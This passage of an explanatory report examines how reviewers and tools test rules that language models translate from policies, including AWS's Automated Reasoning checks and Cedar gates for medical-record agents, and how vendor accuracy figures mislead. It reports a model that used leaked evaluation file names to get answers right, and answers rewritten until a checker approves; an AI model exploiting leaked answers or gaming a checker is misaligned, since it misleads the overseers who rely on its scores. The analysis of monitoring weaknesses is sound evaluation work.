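Siu and colleagues decline to apply their percentages to real work, with good reason. Their participants had just learned the game, whereas compliance staff know their policy well. Checking whether Rule B matches one sentence is easier than checking whether a specification guarantees a win under every possible plan. Staff may also take more care, because a mistake could cost their employer money or get them fired.

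In other ways, reviewing rules in the office is harder than the game. The specifications in the game contained between 17 and 49 symbols, whereas the policy model from the 274-page document had 1,467 rules. Deciding whether a whole set of rules ever allows an unapproved refund is much like the task in the experiment, because the reviewer has to consider every combination of calls. And if most translated rules are correct, a reviewer who has approved 50 in a row may expect the next one to be correct too.

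The 45% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often compliance officers would be right, but the tendency to approve is more likely to carry over to them. Siu and colleagues found signs of this tendency when they reanalyzed an earlier study, in which students and researchers trained in another temporal logic judged whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula. Those participants scored higher, with only two answers to choose from, but still tended to have more trouble with sequences that did not satisfy the formula.

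Siu and colleagues propose that software could show people several specifications and have them pick the valid one, rather than judge whether a single specification is valid. The bank's officer might see Rule B with and without "the same charge" and have to choose one, so the officer could no longer approve everything. They also suggest showing examples of what a specification allows. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) starts from the same idea, that people who can't write temporal logic may still be able to judge a concrete case.

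### Help from a language model

A model can explain a rule or suggest a correction, which may help a reviewer or only make a bad rule more convincing. In *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?*, Capozucca, Yampolskyi and colleagues (2025) studied computer science undergraduates learning the B-Method, in which a specification defines a system's possible states and the operations that change them. The students first wrote a specification without ChatGPT and later another of similar difficulty with it.

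| Year | Students | Average score without ChatGPT | Average score with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 | 77.9% | 59.8% |
| 2024 | 10 | 73.3% | 70.9% |

Students who gave ChatGPT little credit for their work tended to write better specifications. Relying on it may not have caused the lower scores, because weaker students may have needed more help. No control group did both tasks without ChatGPT. The first task counted for 30% of the course mark, but students had no incentive to take part in the study. The instructions for the second task encouraged students to reuse as much of ChatGPT's output as they could without sacrificing correctness. The free versions at the time used GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4, which are far behind current models.

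A more recent study, *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), had a better result. Seven master's students added specifications to short programs, using an AI tool half of the time. With the tool, they succeeded in 18 of 21 tasks (85.7%). The programs came with tests that passed only if the specification was correct, so the students could find out immediately whether a suggestion worked, an advantage that policy staff usually lack.

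People who can't check an answer have to decide whether to trust it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, together with a language model's answers. Each person judged eight answers, of which four were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw something different alongside the answers:

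| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments are persuasive without being informative. Their figures only partly support this. One-sided arguments led people to accept more wrong answers, but they increased acceptance of right answers by more. The paper measures false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and this share was highest among people who saw no explanation. The differences are also small. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 54.2% and 58.0% is about four judgements, and the main text reports no significance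 tests.

Showing arguments for and against an answer was the only display that clearly reduced the acceptance of wrong answers while raising the acceptance of right ones. AWS's fidelity report shows only the statements that justify each rule. For Rule B, a second column could give the best argument against approving the rule: "The policy does not say whether one approval covers two refunds."

It also matters whether an explanation is about the result or about how the model reached it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people judged whether an AI agent had completed computer tasks correctly. When the agent had failed, they were right 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% with a view focused on the outcome. Some participants said they trusted the result because the steps seemed logical. The tasks were not evenly distributed among the displays, so differences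 in task difficulty may explain part of the gap. Still, a reviewer of Rule B probably gains more from seeing which refunds it blocks than from reading how the translator interpreted the sentence.

### Drawing a policy

The displays so far rely on the reviewer already knowing what the rule should do. *Sketch-Based Access Control* (Monteiro and Das, 2026) describes a system for people who have only a rough idea. Users draw who may use which device, with any mixture of arrows, icons and notes. A language model turns the drawing into rules with four parts: who, what, which action and when. It then points out ambiguities and risks, and generates short scenarios for the user to check. Clicking on a rule highlights the parts of the drawing it came from.

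Fourteen people used the system to draw access rules for situations from their own homes and workplaces. They wrote down their preferences before starting, and 11 of them added people, devices or conditions while drawing. One participant forgot to include a manager, so the system defaulted to giving the manager no access. Another realized using a device and changing its settings should be separate permissions.

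Participants in Monteiro and Das's study rated how well the final policies matched their intent at 4.71 out of 5. That rating measures satisfaction, not accuracy, and people are poor judges of their own accuracy in reading rules. In Siu and colleagues' experiment, participants were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Monteiro and Das had no comparison group, did not connect the rules to software that could enforce them, and used scenarios with at most two devices and two groups of people. Their study is therefore good evidence that drawing and questioning help people develop a policy, but it doesn't establish that the resulting rules were correct.

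### The missing study of policy staff

A short search turned up no controlled study of policy staff reviewing rules that a language model had translated, although one may exist. The closest match is *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025). In it, two small groups, whose members included lawyers and ethicists, repaired a set of formal rules about social, legal and ethical requirements. They worked once with existing software and once with help from a language model. Both groups removed every conflict and redundancy within the 25 minutes allowed when they had the model, but fixed half of the errors without it.

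These were the right kinds of people, but the task was different. Software can confirm that two rules no longer conflict, but not that the repair follows the policy. A group could remove the conflict between the airline's two rules by deleting the refund for passengers denied boarding, and the software would report that the conflict was resolved.

Until better evidence exists, a signature from policy staff is weak proof that a rule is correct. This also matters when an organisation decides who may edit the rule. The organisation can measure its own reviewers by planting errors, as Merigoux and colleagues did. The bank could prepare a test copy of its rules in which one version of Rule B lacks "the same charge", another has 5000 instead of 500, and a third allows 30 hours instead of 30 minutes, then count how many of the errors the reviewers find. Most of the rules in the test should be correct,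 so that a reviewer who rejects everything does not get a perfect score.

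## Testing the rules on concrete cases

A compliance officer who can't read `formerly within 30m` can still judge whether a particular refund should go through. Suppose a supervisor approves a $1,200 refund at 9:29 and the agent tries to issue it at 10:00. Under the bank's policy, the refund should not go through because the approval is 31 minutes old. If the gate allows it, the officer has found a fault.

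### Why cases are easier to judge than formulas

In a puzzle that psychologists have studied since 1966, four cards show 3, 8, blue and red. Each card has a number on one side and a colour on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test whether every card with an even number is blue on the back. Most find this hard. The answer is the 8 and the red card, because no other card could break the rule.

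People usually solve the same puzzle when it involves catching someone who breaks a social rule. A bank's version might have four refund files marked "$300", "$1,200", "approved" and "not approved". To check that every refund above $500 had approval, an auditor has to open the $1,200 file and the one marked "not approved". Compliance staff routinely do this kind of checking. The puzzle also suggests testing the cases that could break the rule.

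Some evidence comes from programming. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes TiCoder, a tool for people who ask a language model to write code. It looks for inputs on which candidate programs give different outputs, turns them into small tests, and asks the user to answer each with "yes", "no" or "undefined". In an experiment with 15 professional developers, those using the tool judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often as those without it. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), the original report of the experiment, adds that people made more mistakes with a version built around outputs than with one built around pass-or-fail answers.

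The sample was small, at fifteen developers, and they could read the code as well as the tests. Still, the format suits policy staff because an officer can answer "allowed", "blocked" or "the policy doesn't say" for each refund. The third answer points to a gap in the policy.

### Writing the cases

Past decisions are a good first source of test cases, especially complaints and refunds that staff had to escalate. Public administrations test tax and benefits software in a similar way. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) reports that some departments write cases by hand, work out the results from the law, and compare them with the software's output. At the bank, the officer should record what the policy requires in each case, which may differ from what the clerk did at the time.

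Most past refunds are ordinary, so the officer also has to add cases at the limits. *Understanding on the Edge* (Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt, 2026) explains that software often fails where one kind of behaviour meets another, and presents these limits as pairs of similar inputs with different results. For example, `a.b@example.com` is a valid email address, but the same address with two dots in a row is not. The bank's equivalent is a refund of $500 and one of $501, both without approval.

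Testers often struggle to explain why a pair matters, so Akbarova and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write explanations and asked 27 software professionals to rate them. About 64% of the ratings were positive and 17% negative. One explanation, for a function that creates dates, contained an invented claim, and most participants did not find that explanation useful. A model can therefore draft the reason for including a case, but a person has to check it.

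Exceptions need test cases too. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a system in which subject experts write the tests that a set of legal rules must pass. Each test gives an applicant's details and an expected result of eligible, ineligible or undetermined. The tests include ordinary cases, edge cases, and exceptions that override other rules. The system reruns all of them whenever somebody revises the rules, but they cover only the situations the experts thought of.

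The officer should write down the expected answer before seeing the system's. In the experiment by Siu and colleagues, people tended to approve faulty specifications, and an officer who has already read "allowed" may look for reasons to agree. It also helps to record which sentence of the policy supports the answer, so that a colleague can check it.

### A test set for Rules A and B

Rule A permits refunds of up to $2,500 between 9:00 and 17:00 UTC. Rule B blocks refunds above $500 unless a supervisor has approved that charge within the last 30 minutes. Unless noted, every refund in the table below happens at 10:00 UTC and every approval is for the charge being refunded. The last column gives an error that would produce the wrong answer.

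| Refund | Expected | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| $20, no approval | Allowed | The refund tool counts in cents |
| $500, no approval | Allowed | Rule B has "at least 500" |
| $501, no approval | Blocked | Rule B has 5000 |
| $1,200, approval 29 minutes old | Allowed | The window is 30 seconds |
| $1,200, approval 31 minutes old | Blocked | The window is 30 hours, or missing |
| $1,200, approval 10 minutes old for a different charge | Blocked | "Same charge" is missing |
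| $1,200, supervisor refused 10 minutes ago | Blocked | Any reply counts as approval |
| $2,500, approval 10 minutes old | Allowed | Rule A has "less than 2500" |
| $2,501, approval 10 minutes old | Blocked | Approval counts as permission |
| $300 at 17:00 | Allowed | Rule A has "before 17:00" |
| $300 at 3:00 | Blocked | The hours and the amount are in separate permissions |
| $300 at 18:30 Paris time in July | Allowed | The gate uses local time |

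Half of the expected answers are "allowed" because a gate that blocked everything would pass any test set made up only of forbidden refunds.

Each blocked refund also breaks the policy in only one way. Suppose the officer had tested the 31-minute approval with a $3,000 refund. Rule A would block that refund regardless of the approval's age, so the "old approval" test would pass even if Rule B had no time window.

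The first row works only if the test sends the amount in the same form as the real refund tool does. A tester who types 20 directly into the rule would not notice that the tool sends 2000. The cases with approvals also need a history, so the test has to replay the supervisor's answer and then the refund, with the right time between them.

Some cases have no expected answer yet. The bank might not have decided whether an approval exactly 30 minutes old is still valid. Or the agent might refund $450 twice on the same charge, with no approval for either refund. Rule B applies to each amount separately, so both refunds go through, although the customer receives $900. The policy doesn't make clear whether this is acceptable. The officer should record the question and ask the policy's owner, because a test based on a guess would look like official policy.

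### Cases that nobody thought of

A solver can produce test cases from the rules themselves, as AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* describes for Automated Reasoning checks. The solver finds situations that the rules allow and shows each as a list of facts, starting with the situations most likely to be wrong. In one example, staff should qualify for parental leave only after 12 months of full-time work, but the solver produces a case in which an employee with three months is eligible. The reviewer gives the case a thumbs down and explains the problem, and the system proposes a change to the rules.

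The list includes the outcome, so the reviewer sees the system's answer before giving their own. A bank could have a colleague cover the eligibility line, ask the officer to fill it in, and then compare the two answers.

A thumbs up saves the situation as a test, which passes if the situation is still possible under the rules. This test is weak on its own because a policy model with no rules would make every situation possible and so pass. The test set also needs cases where the policy requires one outcome and rules out the other.

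The solver can vary only facts represented by variables. If the translator left the charge number out of Rule B, no generated case would mention charges. The officer would see a $1,200 refund go through with a ten-minute-old approval and would rightly find nothing wrong. Generated cases can therefore expose a wrong number or a missing limit on an existing variable, but a person reading the policy has to notice when a fact is missing from the rules.

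CUTECat, a tool by Goutagny and colleagues, generates test cases for programs in Catala, a language that keeps code beside the text of the law. Their example is a tax of 20%, reduced to 10% for households earning up to $10,000 and to 15% for those with three or more children. CUTECat runs the program on one household and records the conditions that led to the result. It then reverses one of those conditions, uses a solver to find a household that meets the new set, and runs the program again. Eventually it tries a household that earns $9,000 and has three children. Both exceptions apply, and the program stops with an error because neither has priority.

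For France's housing benefits, the tool generated 186,390 tests in under seven hours of computing time. A person who checked one a minute would need more than 3,100 hours. The program reports conflicts and crashes itself, so nobody has to check for those. But somebody has to know the right benefit amount to notice a plausible wrong one, and people have time to check only a small selection of the tests this way.

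To make that checking easier, CUTECat chooses round amounts where it can. A solver might return $10,000.01 as an income above $10,000, but a lawyer would rather work with $11,000. The round number is easier to calculate with but is a worse test of the limit, so a good test set needs both kinds of amount. For example, if the program wrongly started the full rate at $10,500, a household with $11,000 would still get the right result.

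Comparing several translations of the same text also produces cases. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine language models translate ten provisions of EU law. The translations used different variables, so another model matched the concepts they had in common. A solver then found the combinations of facts on which two translations gave different results. Of the 304 pairs with enough in common to compare, roughly half disagreed on at least one combination. A model turned 148 selected disagreements into short stories that a lawyer could judge.

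In one story, a company sells police forces a system that infers people's race from their faces. Four translations of the EU's AI Act prohibited the system and four did not. They differed over an exception for law enforcement, which four translations applied only to lawfully acquired data. Legal commentators also disagree about this exception.

In another story, a gym manager improvises a contract clause that limits the gym's liability for injuries to €500, and cannot prove that the customer negotiated it. One translation wrongly found the clause fair because it required two conditions where the law requires only one. A second translation correctly found it unfair, but both translations shared a different mistake that comparing them could not reveal. Vernie and Grabmair therefore treat a lawyer's agreement with one outcome as only weak evidence that the whole translation is correct. They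 also did not check whether each story accurately described the facts the solver had found.

### Finding out why a test failed

When a test of a chatbot's answer fails, the rule may be wrong, or the system may have misread the wording of the test. Suppose an employee writes that they have worked full-time for two years, and the chatbot replies that they can take parental leave. The tester expects the system to accept the reply. But if the language model records two years as `tenureMonths = 2`, the system rejects the reply, even though the rule requiring 12 months of tenure is correct.

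The right fix is to say in the variable's description that it counts months, so two years is 24. If someone instead lowers the rule's threshold to two months, the test passes, but employees with three months' service then qualify for leave.

Solver-generated cases separate the two causes because their facts are already values of variables, such as `tenureMonths = 24`, so there are no sentences to translate. As Bayless and colleagues point out, the solver also supplies the result that provably follows from the rules. If that result is wrong under the policy, the fault must be in the policy model. AWS recommends reviewing these cases first, then adding questions and answers in ordinary language. When one of the later tests fails, the tester can enter the facts by hand and run it again. If it passes, the translation was at fault. If it still fails, either the rule or the expected answer is wrong,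 so somebody should reread the policy before changing the rule.

A repair can introduce an error. In AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy*, an example policy requires "12+ months" of service for parental leave. In the suggested repair, this becomes "more than 12 months", and the rule becomes `tenureMonths > 12`. An employee with exactly 12 months qualifies under the policy but not under the new rule. Tests using 3 months and 24 months would both pass despite this error.

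Reviewers should also check what the system translated when a test passes. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the system may accept the claim.

The tests of the bank's gate use tool calls instead of sentences, which could be misread, so a failure points to an error in the rule, the expected answer, or the test setup.

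### Vetting an airline's refund policy

Bayless and colleagues used tests to correct their translation of Ryanair's refund policy, where they found the contradiction about passengers denied boarding. The tests came from sentences in the policy and from questions and answers written by a language model and by three people. People decided the correct label for each test. Of the 62 tests, 44 contained an answer the policy supported and 18 did not.

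| | Before vetting | After vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Supported answers accepted | 11 of 44 (25%) | 20 of 44 (45.5%) |
| Unsupported answers accepted | 2 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

The first row is the system's recall, the share of acceptable answers that it accepts. The second row counts false approvals. The paper gives the original false-positive rate as 8.7%, but two out of 18 is 11.1%. The vetting took several person-hours. The type of failure helped people decide what to repair. For example, text the system could not translate, or translated inconsistently, usually meant that a variable was missing or unclear.

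The fall in false approvals comes from only two answers. If the vetting had been as likely to break a correct verdict as to repair a wrong one, there would still have been a one in four chance that both changes were repairs. A system that wrongly approved 15% of unsupported answers would wrongly approve none of 18 about one time in 20. The improvement in recall is stronger evidence because it involves at least nine answers, but the vetted system still rejected more than half of the answers it should have accepted.

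People also ran some of the tests while correcting the rules. They held out about a third of the tests, but the paper doesn't report those results separately. If the unsupported answers were spread evenly, only about six came from the held-out tests. The study is good evidence that a few hours of vetting can make a policy model more useful on the kinds of questions its testers ask. It can't establish that the corrected model makes no false approvals, or that another team would do as well with another policy.

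### Why some tests have to be held out

A test stops being independent evidence once someone has used it to repair the rules. This matters more now that software can make the repairs. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announces a feature that works out what to change in a policy so that it passes the user's tests. A perfect score afterwards shows that the feature worked, but the rules may be wrong in every case the tests left out.

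Suppose Rule B lacks the "same charge" condition, and the only test for this is an approval for a $40 charge followed by a $1,200 refund on a different charge. A poor repair could require the approved charge and the refund to have the same *amount*. The rule would then pass the test, but an approval for one $1,200 charge would still allow a refund on a different $1,200 charge. A held-out case with two equal charges would expose the mistake. Once somebody has used that case to correct the rule, the bank needs a new held-out case for the next round.

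### When the tests share the encoder's mistake

Held-out tests help less if the same person wrote the rules and all of the tests. If that person assumed that the $500 limit applies to each refund separately, they would expect the two $450 refunds to go through, and every test based on that assumption would pass. A fraud investigator who has seen customers split refunds might expect the second one to need approval.

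*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, from November 2026, measures how much this can distort results. Jinhyung Bae wrote a program that decides whether a Korean company counts as a small or medium enterprise, a status that brings tax and other benefits. Bae compared its decisions with 10,901 statements of status that 1,677 listed companies had made in their annual reports for 2015 to 2023. None of these statements were based on Bae's reading of the law.

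The program agreed with 89.1% of the statements. Agreement was only 76.8% for companies whose average revenue was within 20% of the limit for their industry, which again shows why test sets need boundary cases. Adding a temporary provision from outside the main text of the statute, together with a rule that companies could use a grace period only once, raised agreement for 2015 to 2017 from 83–86% to 89–90%.

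Four language models then wrote their own versions of the program. These are the results for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash:

| What the model received | Agreement with Bae's program | Agreement with company statements |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the relevant provisions | 98.9% | 89.0% |
| No legal text | 93.9% | 86.6% |

The model's rules would have looked almost perfect if Bae had graded them only against the program's answers. Supplying the law would also have seemed to improve them by 5 percentage points, but the improvement was 2.4 points when they were graded against the companies' statements. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a faithful copy of Bae's program repeats its errors. Similarly, when an encoder writes the tests, the tests repeat the encoder's errors.

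The records also provided evidence about a disputed clause. Some companies that had outgrown new limits could keep their status until March 2018, but the law is unclear about whether they could then use the ordinary three-year grace period. Bae's program assumes that they could not. The two readings give different answers for 189 of the statements, and 130 of those fit Bae's reading. That majority doesn't settle the legal question, and no court or ministry has settled it. However, tests based only on Bae's reading would not have revealed the ambiguity.

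Independent records have faults too, so the 89.1% measures agreement with a useful but imperfect record. The companies were judging their own status, and some seem to have repeated the previous year's sentence. About 2% of the statements were misread in an early version of the data, and correcting them turned an almost even split on the disputed clause into a clear majority. The program also lacked facts about ownership and about grace periods before 2015. These gaps probably explain more of the remaining disagreements than misreadings of the law do.

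Bae also used the records to correct when the program starts the grace period. To check for overfitting, Bae chose the start date using half of the companies and tested it on the other half. Agreement there was 89.2%, compared with 86.8% for the alternative. A bank could likewise correct its rules using half of its past refunds and test them on the other half. Replaying logged tool calls makes this practical on a larger scale.

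Any model that writes or repairs the rules must also have no access to the answers. Bae discarded a first round of results after finding the names of evaluation files in 33 of 78 logs. In that round, the model gave the correct revenue limit every time without being given the law. After Bae isolated it from the project's files, it was correct 60% of the time on the same cases.

For Rules A and B, the most independent cases would come from upheld complaints, audit findings and refunds that supervisors refused. Where no record exists, someone who has not seen the formal rules can write the expected answers from the policy, and a second person can answer the same cases separately. In the Korean study, a second reader who could not see Bae's answers agreed with them on 352 of the 353 statements that both readers decided. They differed mostly on statements that said only "not applicable", which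 Bae left undecided and the second reader usually counted as a "no". Refund cases on which two careful readers disagree in this way should go back to the policy's owner before anyone uses them as tests.

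## Judging the accuracy figures of rule-checking systems

A company has probably seen a vendor's accuracy figure before it tests its own rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure. In their paper on the same service, Bayless and colleagues report two figures, both correct, that measure different things: one result is above 99%, while in the main test the system approved only 15% of the correct answers.

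### How the system checks an answer

Automated Reasoning checks turn an answer into premises (the facts it relies on) and conclusions (the claims it makes). Under the park's policy, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes the premise `totalAdmissionFund ≥ 50` and the conclusion `isEntryAllowed`. Three language models each translate the answer, using the variables in the policy model.

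A solver then compares the translations by meaning. A translation supports a claim if the claim follows from it, so "anyone with $40 can enter" supports "anyone with $50 can enter". A claim's confidence score is the share of translations that support it. Suppose two models translate an answer as "the visitor cannot enter" and the third translates it as "the visitor can enter". The two claims score 2/3 and 1/3. By default a claim needs support from all three translations, so the system checks neither claim against the rules and reports an ambiguous translation.

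That is one of seven possible findings:

| Finding | Meaning | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long | None described |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few translations agree | Two translations and a situation where they differ |
| No translations | The policy model's variables cannot express the text | The untranslated text |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules | The rules involved |
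| Invalid | The conclusion contradicts the rules and premises | The rules involved |
| Valid | The conclusion follows from the rules and premises | The rules involved |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion may be true or false | A scenario for each outcome |

Only a "valid" result counts as approval in the paper's figures. According to AWS, the service returns its findings but does not block anything itself, so the company's own application has to decide whether to send the answer, rewrite it or ask the customer for more information.

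### What the 99% counts

Bayless and colleagues tested the system on 563 answers to questions about 59 documents. Of these, 377 were correct and 186 deserved rejection. They made most of the bad answers by altering good ones, for example by removing a condition or reversing a "yes", and they acknowledge that real chatbots may make different mistakes. Nobody had corrected the policy models. With the strictest setting, the 1,689 decisions (three for each answer) were:

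| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (1,131) | 169 | 962 |
| Answers that deserved rejection (558) | 10 | 548 |

Three different percentages follow from these counts:

- Soundness is 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. It is the share of all decisions that were not false approvals.
- Recall, the share of correct answers approved, is 169/1,131, or 14.9%.
- The share of approvals that were wrong is 10/179, or 5.6%.

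Bayless and colleagues emphasise soundness because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any one request is to get a false approval. The 5.6% figure is more useful to someone reading an approved answer, because it is the share of approved answers that were wrong, about one in 18.

A system can score high on soundness by approving very little. One that approved nothing would score 100%, and one that approved 179 answers at random would make 59 false approvals and still score about 96.5%. Automated Reasoning checks made only 10 false approvals and scored 99.4%, so the system does distinguish good answers from bad ones, but this adds only about three points to its score. Soundness also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If only 1% of its answers were wrong, a checker that approved everything would score 99%.

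AWS advertises accuracy in its notices, which normally means the share of all decisions that were right. That share was 42% in this test. AWS does not describe the test behind its own figure in the notices, so the figure may come from other data or from a policy that people had corrected.

Even a small rate of false approvals adds up. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, estimated that an agent with a 0.1% error rate has about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*). By the same arithmetic, a service with 99.4% soundness has about a 45% chance of at least one false approval in 100 answers.

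### The price of a false approval

Other checkers in the same test approved more correct answers and more wrong ones. The rows for approving nothing and approving everything are calculated for comparison:

| Checker | Correct approvals | False approvals | Soundness | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 6.6% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, strictest setting | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% |
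| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 55.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares several sampled answers | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 86.3% |
| Approve everything | 1,131 | 558 | 67.0% | 100% |

LINC, the 2023 system that pairs a language model with a theorem prover, has the highest soundness of the real systems. However, it failed to produce a verdict in 696 of the 1,689 cases, and a failure counts the same as a correct rejection under this measure.

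A company can choose between these checkers by comparing the cost of a false approval with the cost of a wrong rejection. Automated Reasoning checks made 39 fewer false approvals than the Sonnet judge but 453 more wrong rejections, so they are the better of the two only if a false approval costs more than about 12 wrong rejections. If it costs more than about 17, having a person handle every answer would be cheaper still, assuming the person makes no mistakes.

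These thresholds apply to a test in which a third of the answers were bad. For a chatbot that gives bad answers 5% of the time, the thresholds would be roughly 110 and 160. They are also imprecise, because the ten false approvals may come from as few as four different answers. A bank could repeat the calculation with its own counts and costs.

### Revising the rejected answers

Bayless and colleagues defend the low recall by arguing that a rejection is not a failure. Wrongly telling a customer "you qualify at 0% interest" does real harm in a regulated industry, but a language model can revise a rejected answer or a person can take over. In their experiment with vetted policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%.

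Most of the gain came from answers whose truth depended on missing information. The two scenarios in the feedback show the model which condition to add. At the bank, "Yes, right away" might become "Yes, if a supervisor has approved it in the last 30 minutes". The new answer is correct, but the customer still doesn't know whether the refund will go through.

After three rounds, 54% of the answers were still not approved. One check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, so the checks alone take 20 to 60 seconds for an answer that needs all three rounds. When the translations disagreed, only about a quarter of the answers became valid within five rounds of revision, and Bayless and colleagues found it more effective to repair the policy model than to revise the answers.

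The main weakness of the 46% figure is that the system judged the revised answers itself. When a model rewrites an answer until the checker approves it, each round may correct the answer, but it is also another chance for the checker to misinterpret the wording and approve a wrong answer.

Bayless and colleagues used outside judges in a separate experiment on the benchmark questions, where ten rounds of revision raised approvals from 10.5% to 23.6%. With a panel of three language-model judges that had to agree, the soundness of the final results was 89.9%, which implies that the panel rejected about 43% of the answers the system had approved. But the same kind of panel rejected 68% of correct answers in the main test. A more lenient judge rejected about 26% of the approved answers, compared with 29% of correct answers in the main test. These results are consistent with nearly every approved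 answer being correct, but they cannot establish it.

Human labels provide better evidence, but there are few of them. Annotators marked 14 of the questions as unanswerable from the documents. After revision, Automated Reasoning checks approved an answer to one of these, while the four other methods each approved answers to between 9 and 14. To test the defence properly, people would have to judge the revised answers that the system approved, including those in the 46%.

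### A block rate for medical-record agents

An enforcement gate makes the equivalent of a wrong rejection when it blocks an action that the policy permits. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, report block rates that do not separate wrong blocks from correct ones. Their company, Sondera, built a pipeline in which Gemini 3 Pro writes Cedar rules from an agent's instructions, tools and written policy. Cedar's tools check the rules for errors, and another model judges whether they match the text.

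They used the policy for a medical-records assistant that Hong and colleagues had created, which contains 88 requirements. Hong and colleagues had coded 23 of these by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of the agent and counted those in which their Cedar rules blocked something. The table covers the runs in which the agent tried to write to a patient's record, for example to order medication:

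| The agent's tools | Ordinary tasks blocked | Adversarial tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| General web requests | 89 of 89 (100%) | 34 of 34 (100%) |
| Specific medical-record tools | 79 of 84 (94%) | 33 of 33 (100%) |
| The same tools with the 23 hand-coded checks | 85 of 86 (99%) | 32 of 32 (100%) |

Mondl and colleagues compare their block rates with the violations that the 23 hand-coded checks detect, and attribute their higher rates to better coverage of the policy. Better coverage may be part of the explanation, but rules that block permitted actions would also raise the rates. According to Hong and colleagues, none of the 300 ordinary tasks was designed to provoke violations. A single rule that blocked every write would have scored 100% in every row of the table, even though it would have prevented the assistant from ordering any medication.

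At least one of the printed rules conflicts with the written policy. It blocks any service request with a stated priority other than "stat" (the medical term for "immediately"), including requests marked "routine". The policy says that the agent should mark a request as urgent only if the user asked for that, and another Cedar rule enforces this. Unless the user asked for urgency, a request therefore passes both rules only if it has no stated priority.

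Mondl and colleagues copied the "stat" rule from Hong and colleagues' code to make the comparison fair, and they acknowledge that it does not follow from the policy. The rule fired 280 times, and these firings still count as blocks.

Two other rules fired 416 times each, and both depend on the same record of whether the agent restated the patient's identity and the user confirmed the action. The policy requires a block if the user never confirmed, but the block was a mistake if the replay software failed to recognise a confirmation, and the block rate is the same in either case.

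Counting the requirements that the rules cover would measure coverage more directly. The paper's appendix traces 19 rules to the policy's text and 20 to the earlier code. The 19 rules cannot be compared directly with the 23 hand-coded requirements, because one rule may cover several requirements, but they do not by themselves show broader coverage.

A high block rate doesn't prove the rules are bad, either, because in live use a blocked agent can ask for confirmation and try again, which a replay of old runs cannot capture. Hong and colleagues measured completed tasks as well as violations, and their agent completed 67% of the ordinary tasks with the 23 checks and 59% with the same tools and no checks. Mondl and colleagues say they measured coverage "rather than agent utility", and warn that developers may switch off rules that get in the way too often. To show that their rules are right,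 they would need to have people judge whether the policy permitted each blocked action, and to test in live use how many tasks the agent can still complete.

### Claims of mathematical certainty

Some vendors claim more than 99% accuracy. Mzekandaba reports that at the launch of AWS Greenlight in December 2026, Garman said mathematical logic proves "there is no chance of misinterpretation". In *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, Wheatley (2026) reports AWS's claim that companies will need to test each rule only once because a proof covers every situation.

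A proof can show that a gate follows a formal rule for every possible tool call, but the policy may have been misinterpreted when it was translated into that rule. If Rule B lacks the words "same charge", a solver can still prove that the gate always follows Rule B. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a gate with proved checks on tool calls, limits its guarantees to "the formal specification and trusted inputs". People still have to establish that the specification matches the policy and that the inputs are true.

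### What to ask the vendor

Raza and Milic-Frayling, in *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, present their method's precision (the share of its approvals that are right) together with the share of cases it covers. A buyer should ask for at least that pair, and preferably for all four counts: correct approvals, false approvals, correct rejections and wrong rejections. For a gate, the same counts apply to allowed and blocked actions. An auditor can then ask:

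- What would a system score if it approved nothing, or blocked everything? If it would beat the product, the figure needs a companion, such as recall or completed tasks.
- Who decided which results were correct? The best answer is people who know the policy and did not see the system's verdict.
- How common were bad answers in the test, and how common are they in the buyer's own service?
- How many *different* bad answers did the test include? Even if a system rejected all of 186 independent bad answers, its true rate of false approvals could plausibly be as high as 1.6%. Ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 bad answers and no false approvals.
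- Did people correct the rules before the test, and had they already seen the test cases?
- What happened after each rejection? The vendor should be able to give the waiting time, the share of cases that reached a person and the share of tasks that the agent completed.
- Does the figure include mistakes in translating the policy, or only mistakes in applying the finished rules?

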